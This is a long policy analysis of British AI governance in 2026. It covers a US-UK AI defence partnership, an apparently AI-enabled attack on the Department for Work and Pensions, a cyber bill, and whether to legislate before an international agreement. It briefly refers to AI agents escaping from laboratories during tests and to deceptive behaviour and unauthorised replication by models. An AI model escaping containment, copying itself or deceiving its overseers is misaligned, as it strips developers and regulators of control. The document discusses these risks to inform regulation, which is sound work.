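That morning, the Prime Minister's Office had given more detail in *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026), which calls the plan an "AI and Autonomy partnership" and announces "the launch of work" on it. The Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would speed up the delivery of "trusted, interoperable capabilities", meaning systems that both armed forces can rely on and that can exchange data. These systems would help Britain detect threats and deter adversaries "from sea lanes to air space".

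The partnership's name and the agencies involved suggest military technology. "Autonomy" here refers to machines, such as drones, that carry out a task without a person steering them. The press release does not mention cyber-attacks when it describes the partnership, and it gives no role to AISI or the NCSC. Listeners in New York could easily have expected a plan for cyber defence, though, because Burnham had talked about cyber-attacks on British companies earlier in the speech.

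The press release gave more emphasis to a torpedo test. A week earlier, in British waters, a 12-metre undersea drone called Excalibur had fired a heavyweight torpedo that the United States and Australia developed together. Neither Britain nor the United States had launched one from an uncrewed undersea vessel before. The test was part of AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. Downing Street said the AI partnership would build on AUKUS technology.

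Very little has followed. Business Quarter noted the next day that the government had published no detailed timetable, spending commitment or list of projects. By 6 December, neither government was known to have published any of these, or a signed agreement. Wes Streeting, the defence secretary, had a chance to give an update in October, when he spoke in Washington about British and American defence innovation. *UK Defence Secretary Wes Streeting Calls for Renewed US-UK Defence Innovation Partnership* (2026), a summary based on government material, covers cheap drones, a missile system and faster procurement, but not the AI partnership.

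Trump and Burnham may not have discussed the partnership at all. The Prime Minister's Office's *PM meeting with President Trump of the United States* (2026) lists trade, migration, Iran, Ukraine, Diego Garcia, the Falklands and the imprisoned British citizen Jimmy Lai, but not AI. Official accounts of meetings are selective, but Downing Street would have had strong reason to mention any praise from Trump on the day Burnham announced the partnership.

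Britain's AI deal with Ukraine, a month earlier, was more definite. It gives British start-ups, researchers and engineers insights from Avengers, Ukraine's military AI platform (UK government, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, 2026). By October, according to Streeting, universities and companies were already using the platform's data.

### What the partnership could consist of

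Any fuller description of the partnership is inference. The most likely starting point is surveillance at sea, given the emphasis on sea lanes and AUKUS. Britain relies on undersea cables and pipelines that nobody can guard along their whole length. Drones, ships and satellites could feed data to software that learns normal traffic patterns and flags unusual behaviour, such as a ship slowing down over a cable with its tracking signal off. If British and American systems used the same data formats, either navy could act on the other's alerts.

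Early access to new AI models would do more for power companies and hospitals. A developer might give British defenders a model a few weeks before release so they could search for flaws in the software that infrastructure depends on. They would report any flaws to the software's maker, which would write fixes for operators to install. Installation could be the slowest stage, so a few weeks' notice would help more with finding flaws than with fixing them. A water company, for example, may have to wait months before it can safely shut down the equipment that controls a pump.

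AISI already has some early access through voluntary arrangements with companies. An agreement between governments could add a promise that Washington would not cut Britain off the way it cut off foreign customers in June. That promise would probably be the most valuable part of the partnership, but the two named bodies would probably struggle to deliver it. The Commerce Department imposed the June controls, while the American body in the partnership belongs to the Pentagon.

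The two countries could also share more information about threats. They have exchanged intelligence since the 1940s, and their cyber agencies often issue joint warnings, so the missing information is mostly held by AI companies. When a hacker uses a commercial model, the developer may be able to see the account and the instructions, while the victim sees only the break-in. It would help British investigators considerably if American developers could pass such records to the NCSC quickly.

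Joint testing has the best precedent. In April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum for their AI safety institutes to test frontier models together. By the end of that year the institutes had jointly tested one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI before release. The new partnership could test military AI in a similar way, with each country accepting the other's results. According to Business Quarter, such systems need clear limits on what they may do, resistance to manipulation and defined human oversight, among other things. These requirements are close to Burnham's guardrails on human intervention and independent checks, so shared military tests might produce methods that civilian standards could use.

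| Existing arrangement | What it already provides | What the partnership might add |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes | Shared intelligence and joint warnings | Developers' records of how attackers use their models |
| AI institutes' memorandum (2024) | Joint tests of frontier models | Joint tests of military AI |
| AUKUS | Joint work on undersea drones and other advanced technology | Faster delivery to the armed forces |

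The partnership would be worth little unless it added something to the technology partnerships Britain and the United States have already announced, which have had mixed results. The UK government's *The Atlantic Declaration* (2023) listed "U.S.-UK leadership in critical and emerging technologies" among its five aims. In 2025 the two countries signed a Technology Prosperity Deal that made AI a priority. Disputes over Britain's digital services tax and its regulation of the internet have since affected the deal, according to *英美拟构建AI防务伙伴关系*, a commentary by Guan Shanhai (2026) in the Chinese military newspaper *China National Defence News*. A defence agreement might be better protected from arguments about tax, but Washington could still link the two.

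### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

In November 2026 hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the state pension and most benefits for people of working age. On 30 November Burnham cited the attack as an example of the danger AI posed at home. The Prime Minister's Office reported him as saying that investigations were continuing but that the "speed and nature" of the attack suggested AI tools had enabled it. The office did not identify the attackers or the tools, or describe what they did to the department's systems.

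Speed is reasonable but not conclusive evidence of AI, because hackers have long used ordinary automated programs that can try thousands of passwords or known weaknesses in minutes. AI is easier to recognise when an attack adapts quickly, for example when intruders reach an unfamiliar system and have working code for it moments later. Investigators can look for this in the department's logs. Firmer proof might have to come from the attackers' computers or from the company whose model they used. If they ran an open-weight model on their own machines, no company would have a record.

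Even if AI was involved, it may not have been decisive. A skilled team could perhaps have done the same thing more slowly, and an old or badly configured system might have let in either a human team or an AI. How the intruders got in probably matters more for preventing another attack than how much of the work AI did. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the cause, an expert-led review of the lessons for the rest of government, and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences.

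### The cyber bill, the new money and the action plan

The government's main legal response to cyber-attacks, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, does not cover the kind of organisation that Burnham used as his example. It would tighten the rules for essential services and bring data centres and managed IT providers into scope. Managed providers run other organisations' computer systems, so an attacker who breaks into one may reach many customers. Government services are outside the new rules for now. Ministers have promised an amendment, but it would only commit them to reviewing whether to include those services.

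When ministers introduced the bill in November 2025, it required organisations to report a serious attack within 24 hours and submit a fuller report within 72 hours. It set maximum fines of £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. Fines of that size should get a company's attention, but they would work badly for a government department because one part of the state would be paying another. Extending the bill to departments would therefore probably require some other penalty.

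A report filed within the 24-hour deadline may come too late to help the first victim. In AISI's tests, the best model typically broke into a hardened network in about fifteen hours, though nobody was defending it. But attackers often reuse a method that works, so a report within a day could still protect the next hospital or water company. The partnership could make reports of attacks from abroad more useful if British officials could immediately ask their American counterparts whether they had seen the same method.

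The Budget's extra £500 million must pay for both testing AI models and protecting public services such as schools and councils. It adds to £200 million from the last Spending Review. The Prime Minister's Office did not say over how many years the government would spend the new money, or whether any was for the American partnership. The sum is large for AISI but small for the public sector. Divided among Britain's more than 30,000 schools alone, it would give each less than £17,000.

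The National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December, may explain how the funding fits together. Downing Street promised "a generational upgrade" to the country's defences, for businesses as well as the public. In April, a minister had called AI-powered cyber defence a "generational endeavour". Defence Online (2026) reports that the minister wanted industry to help build autonomous systems that find and fix weaknesses faster than people can. The number of nationally significant incidents handled by the NCSC had more than doubled in 2025. If the plan includes such autonomous systems, British defenders will need very capable models, and the leading ones are mostly American.

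### Influence in Washington, or more dependence on it

The partnership probably helps Burnham's standards plan a little in the short term. He announced the partnership a few hours after Trump had rejected international control of AI, and it showed that Britain could worry about frontier AI without being hostile to American technology. The Trump administration also prefers partnerships with individual allies to global institutions. If the work goes ahead, British officials will have regular contact with the Pentagon's AI staff, who have their own reasons to care whether an AI system does what its operators want.

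Britain has something to offer in return. Guan reports that Britain sees itself as one of the allies best able to turn America's network of alliances into an advantage in AI, because it already works closely with the United States on intelligence, nuclear forces and cyber operations, and has AISI to test models. Guan also thinks the partnership could steady a relationship strained by the Middle East, the Chagos Islands, the Falklands and Northern Ireland. The commentary is mild for a Chinese military newspaper, which is slightly encouraging for Burnham's hopes of acting as a broker, although it isn't a statement of Chinese policy.

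Britain risks coming to rely on American AI for defence as well as for testing. *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch* (Tinline, 2026), written for Chatham House's magazine, argues that using the most advanced American defence technology weakens Britain's sovereignty, but that Britain can develop its own without losing the alliance. Britain already depends on American weapons, and Streeting put its active purchases through the American government's military sales programme at more than $11 billion. But an AI model that runs on American servers could stop working the day the supplier stops helping, whereas an air force can keep flying a jet for a while without the supplier's help.

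Britain could reduce this risk by insisting in negotiations that the models run on computers in Britain, that it keep its existing copies if relations deteriorate, and that its systems be designed so that engineers can replace one model with another. American companies might refuse to let their most valuable models leave their own servers. Britain would then have to choose between a weaker model it controlled and a stronger one it could lose. The better choice is probably different for a system that guards a port and one that summarises reports.

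Building more AI at home would improve Britain's bargaining position. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, has called for an AI sovereignty plan and warned that Britain could otherwise become merely a high-value customer (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, had made a similar case in April, contrasting a Britain that shapes its own AI future with "one left at its mercy" (DSIT, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*). On 2 December Narayan named the first two winners of a scheme to back British AI companies. *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (Cabinet Office, 2026) presents the scheme partly as a defence measure. This is a start, but Britain is an expensive place to train and run large models because its industrial electricity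 costs three times as much as America's (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

Burnham could also face some trouble at the G20 over the word "autonomy". He wants every government to accept that humans must always retain control over AI systems, while Britain's armed forces work with the Pentagon on machines that act by themselves. The two can be consistent, since a drone might patrol a cable alone and still need a person's permission to fire. But the published guardrails do not specify whether they apply to armed forces, and a Chinese or Indian negotiator could reasonably ask.

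Washington might eventually use the partnership to put pressure on Britain, though for now it contains too little for anyone to withhold. If British forces came to rely on it, an American official who disliked a proposed deadline for incident reports could hint that a joint defence project might run late.

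## New laws if needed: international agreement first or domestic law first

Burnham told the General Assembly that he would bring forward new laws if protecting the British people required them. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised, without that condition, "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026). The government made a similar commitment in the 2024 King's Speech, which announces its planned laws, but no bill followed. Burnham took over without an election, so his MPs won their seats on the 2024 manifesto.

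British officials were blunter with AI companies. According to Hits Radio, they said Britain expected "full visibility over new models" and threatened to legislate to get it. A likely reason is that Anthropic had declined to give the AI Security Institute (AISI) early access to its latest model. Koopman says this intensified questions about the voluntary system. "Full visibility" could mean anything from getting advance notice that a model exists to inspecting how a company uses it internally, and a law would have to specify which. The threat becomes less convincing the longer ministers go without producing a bill.

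### What British law requires now

A frontier developer can release a model in Britain without showing it to the government, submitting evidence that it is safe or asking anyone's permission. If one of its agents escapes during a test, no AI law requires the company to tell the authorities, and ministers have no specific power to halt a dangerous model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed all of these among the ten gaps it identified. It also pointed out that AISI is not a regulator. If the institute thinks a model is unsafe and the developer disagrees, the developer decides what to do with the model.

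General law still applies, including what Business Quarter lists as data protection, equality, consumer protection and the rules for particular sectors. These laws cover familiar wrongs, such as a lender's software discriminating against some applicants, but they are poorly suited to the break-ins of summer 2026. The Computer Misuse Act 1990, for example, makes it a crime to break into a computer, but prosecutors have to prove that a person intended the break-in, and a company whose agent escapes by accident probably did not intend one.

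Rough explains that ministers do have a newer power, under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, to make regulations on AI safety, particularly about harm from illegal AI-generated content. They had not used it by mid-October, and a power designed mainly for illegal content would be an awkward basis for rules about agents. After the summer's incidents the government also announced an "agentic AI incident response capability", which *Computer Weekly* compared to first responders. It depends on being told about incidents, which developers have no duty to report.

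### Parliament's inquiries

Members of both main parties were already pressing ministers on AI regulation. On 4 June Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, opened a Lords debate on whether Britain needed an AI bill covering every sector, and said it did (Hansard, 2026). In the 4 September letter published by the House of Commons, Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face break-in, and what reporting requirements existed for such incidents.

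The most detailed call for a law came eight days before Burnham's speech, in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee of MPs and peers had spent more than a year on its inquiry, holding ten hearings and receiving over 70 written submissions. It heard about software that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected ethnic minorities, and about systems that flagged workers for discipline without good reason. It called the existing law "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some of AI's harms, but none coordinates the others. The committee also thought developers could too easily pass liability to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems, although these users are often less able to spot a fault.

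It wanted a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses and strong penalties. Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties on developers and a ban on software that infers people's emotions (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

The government published its reply on 20 November, six days after the two-month deadline. According to Business Quarter, the government stressed the continuing role of existing specialist regulators. That is a reasonable answer for some of the committee's examples, since a data protection regulator can investigate facial recognition, but a poor one to the complaint that nobody coordinates the regulators. It also has little bearing on frontier AI, because an unreleased model has no specialist regulator. Even the bill the committee wanted might have done little about an agent escaping from a laboratory,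 because the committee was mostly concerned with how organisations use AI on people.

On the day of the UN speech, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published invitations to Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a hearing on frontier AI on 13 October. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) gives some possible questions. MPs might ask whether companies should decide which models need independent testing or the law should require it, and whether companies accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour, unauthorised replication and signs that human control is failing.

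Byrne had also asked Narayan about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied the day after Burnham's speech that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but he did not commit to any of them.

All four companies sent senior policy staff to the hearing. The committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists Lord Booth-Smith for Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon for OpenAI, Owen Larter for Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman for Meta. Booth-Smith had been Sunak's chief of staff when Britain founded AISI. MPs first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put that evidence to the companies. De Zoete, from AISI, and two senior civil servants appeared last.

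It is less clear what the companies accepted, because the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), issued the next day, does not set out each company's answers. Byrne described "disarray among the tech giants" over the rules needed, which suggests that some would accept more than others. Outside the hearing, OpenAI had already asked the US Congress for mandatory testing and clear rules on reporting incidents. Byrne was just as critical of the government, because senior officials had admitted that, three weeks after Burnham promised laws if needed, it had not decided how or when to act.

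The committee published its report on 18 November. Seven of its eleven members, including Byrne, belong to Burnham's own party. They thought that five approaches might be necessary:

- targeted laws and regulations for known risks
- a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with remedies
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
- international cooperation and a convention on AI safety

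The duty to prevent harm is the most interesting of these for frontier AI. British employers have had a similar duty since 1974, when Parliament required them to protect their workers as far as was reasonably practicable, without listing every hazard. Such a duty could still apply after changes in technology had made a fixed test useless. But a developer might learn only in court, after the harm, that its precautions were inadequate. The committee thought each approach had limitations on its own and asked the government to explain how its laws would fit together. The committee therefore saw domestic law and international agreement as parts of one programme.

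### Burnham's answers on 30 November

Twelve days later, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other Commons committees. According to the transcript Byrne published, he told Burnham that Burnham's four guardrails echoed much of the business committee's report. The guardrails did not include the report's demand for legal powers.

When MPs asked whether he would introduce a dedicated AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, Business Quarter reports. He pointed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which provides ways to add regulatory requirements, but acknowledged that it did not fully address AI. The government has no timetable for an AI bill.

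He also accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards before the November 2027 summit because AI was developing so quickly. This is in some tension with his preference for an international agreement first, since earlier safeguards would need some other authority. Companies could adopt them voluntarily, or ministers could use the cyber bill's mechanisms once it becomes law. Ministers could also use government contracts, which they value at £90 billion a year, according to the House of Lords Library. Burnham already plans to judge bidders partly on the jobs and training they create. He could similarly buy AI only from developers that let AISI test it, although a developer with little public-sector business in Britain would lose little by refusing.

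Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Cabinet committees are groups of ministers that can take decisions on behalf of the whole Cabinet. The Prime Minister's Office asked this one to unlock AI's opportunities "while managing it safely". It should help with the problem Ball identified in July, when Burnham divided AI policy among several departments, because ministers can now settle disagreements there. It could also approve a bill quickly. But it has no power over AI companies, and the announcement did not name its other members or set it any deadlines.

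### The case for international agreement first

Burnham compared the task to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed common principles through the G20 and then applied them at home. "That is the kind of approach we need now", Koopman quotes him as saying. Set out in full, the case for this order is roughly:

1. Most frontier developers are abroad, where British law has limited reach.
2. If each country writes its own rules, companies face conflicting demands and markets split.
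3. Agreeing common principles beforehand would prevent this.
4. Britain should therefore wait for the G20 before it passes an AI law.

The business committee's report supports the point about reach, since firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. However, countries routinely regulate foreign companies by setting conditions on what they sell. A Japanese carmaker, for example, must meet British safety rules for the cars it sells in Britain. Google DeepMind also has its headquarters in London, so British law could apply directly to one of the leading developers.

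The reply is that conditions on sale don't cover a model that a company in California uses only for its own research. A developer could also release its products late in Britain, or not at all, at much less cost than losing the EU or US market. So the argument is strong for internal use but fairly weak for products on sale.

A developer that has to repeat similar tests in a dozen countries, with different thresholds and forms, will probably serve the smaller ones last. But the rules already differ, because the EU has a binding AI law and the United States has its own arrangements with developers. Britain could avoid adding much to the burden by copying an existing requirement, such as the incident report in the EU's code of practice. A defender of Burnham's plan to seek international agreement first could answer that copying the EU would look like taking sides just before Britain chairs the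 talks. That worry is reasonable for tests that could delay a release, but the US government seems unlikely to object as strongly to a reporting form that American companies already fill in for the EU.

Common principles would prevent conflicting rules only if they were detailed. The G20's 2019 AI principles did not stop the EU and the United States from taking very different approaches. The banking standards that followed the financial crisis brought national rules closer together, but they specified how banks should calculate their capital. If leaders adopt the Manchester Compact as four general guardrails, Parliament and every other legislature will still have to do nearly all the drafting.

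The history of the financial crisis also fits Burnham's argument less well than he implied. Seven weeks before Gordon Brown's London summit, Parliament passed the Banking Act 2009, which gave the authorities permanent powers to deal with failing banks. Banks were collapsing, and Britain could act alone because they were British. The precedent suggests legislating at home on what a country controls and negotiating about the rest.

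Burnham may have another reason that he did not give MPs. Trump could treat a British law aimed mainly at American companies as a trade dispute, and Burnham needs Trump's cooperation at the G20. But avoiding a dispute this way gives Trump considerable influence over what Parliament considers.

### The case for a British law first

Supporters of an early law can argue that it would strengthen Burnham's negotiating position. He is asking other governments to accept independent checks and incident reporting that Britain does not require. With a law in force, British officials could show their counterparts its wording, what it cost companies and which parts had failed.

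The obvious objection to legislating first is that the EU has a much more detailed AI law than Britain is likely to pass and has not persuaded Washington. A law might also commit Britain to details it later needed to trade away. Parliament could reduce that problem by putting the main duties in an act and leaving deadlines and thresholds to regulations, which ministers can change more easily. A British law would probably still have little effect on the Trump administration, but it might be more useful to countries such as India and Brazil, which could adapt the text.

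The argument from speed is better. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, reported the main result in a letter to Byrne, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though with substantial uncertainty. If that pace held, the eleven months between the Miami and Manchester summits would bring nearly two years of progress at the old rate, at least on well-specified tasks.

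But Parliament is slow too. Ministers introduced the cyber bill in November 2025, and it was still not law more than a year later. An AI bill introduced in January 2027 might not pass before the G20 leaders meet. A new law probably won't bring rapid protection, but the slow process is also a reason not to wait. A bill introduced after the Manchester summit and moving at the same speed would still be in Parliament at the end of 2028. A general election is due by the following summer, so Burnham could run out of time to keep his promise.

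White's letter also shows the limits of relying on voluntary disclosure. Anthropic had redacted parts of METR's report, and on 27 November Byrne asked why. White replied on 4 December that Anthropic would not give the committee the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers to accelerate. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The concern about helping competitors is legitimate, and publishing the material could speed up the race, but the company alone decided who could see it. Commons committees can formally demand papers but have little power to enforce the demand, especially against a company based abroad. A law could let a public body read such material in confidence.

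Some people who work with the companies might worry that compulsion would spoil a useful relationship. AISI's researchers learn things from willing engineers that no statute would list, and a company under legal orders may hand over only the minimum. Parliament could limit this damage by requiring only the access to frontier models that leading companies agreed to in 2023. A company that had honoured that agreement would have little to complain about, and its competitors would have to provide the same access. Anthropic's position leaves some room for this. White's letter refers to five principles for AI safety legislation from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

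The business committee adds an economic argument. Using OECD estimates, it calculated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but it thought people would not adopt AI widely unless they trusted it. That may be true, though the figure estimates the effect of AI, not of regulation. An accountant deciding whether to use a chatbot probably cares more about its mistakes than about how its developer contains unreleased models.

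The best order depends on the measure, because a British law could achieve some of these aims alone and others hardly at all.

| Measure | What a British law could do alone |
|---|---|
| Protecting whistleblowers | Cover people who work for AI companies in Britain |
| Incident reporting | Cover companies that sell in Britain, and incidents that cause harm there |
| Testing before release | Cover models sold in Britain, at the risk of later releases |
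| Checks on internal use | Cover work done in Britain, such as some of Google DeepMind's |
| A limit on recursive self-improvement | Very little, because the research could continue abroad |

On this view, Burnham has good reason to wait for other countries before limiting AI research, but not before protecting whistleblowers or requiring incident reports. Britain can do both without foreign consent and without delaying any product. A short bill covering them would also leave the four guardrails open for negotiation.

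### Ed Davey's treaty

Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, wanted to go much further. Hits Radio reported that in his party conference speech in September he called for a global treaty to pause superintelligent AI and for a new international AI safety agency.

A treaty is the right instrument for a pause. If Britain alone stopped this research, the work would continue in California and China, and Britain would know much less about it. A voluntary pause would also be weak because each company would suspect its rivals of continuing in secret. An agency with inspectors could reassure governments that others were complying, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

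Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, but AI inspectors would have to judge what a company was doing with its computers. A data centre that trains a forbidden model may look much like one that serves customers. The treaty would also need a test for superintelligence that inspectors could apply before anyone built it, because a pause that began afterwards would come too late. Inspectors might deal with both problems by monitoring the largest training runs, but any limit on computing power would need frequent revision because better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount.

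Politics is the larger obstacle, because the United States will not accept a new global authority while Trump is president. Davey could reply that governments should prepare a treaty before an accident makes them want one, and that American policy may change under another president. Those are fair reasons to begin the legal and technical work, but that work would offer little protection in 2027.

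Even with a treaty, Britain would need to legislate, because a treaty does not change British law until Parliament passes an act to carry it out. A minister who wanted to enforce Davey's pause at a London laboratory would therefore need a power to stop AI development. The business committee found in November that this power was missing.
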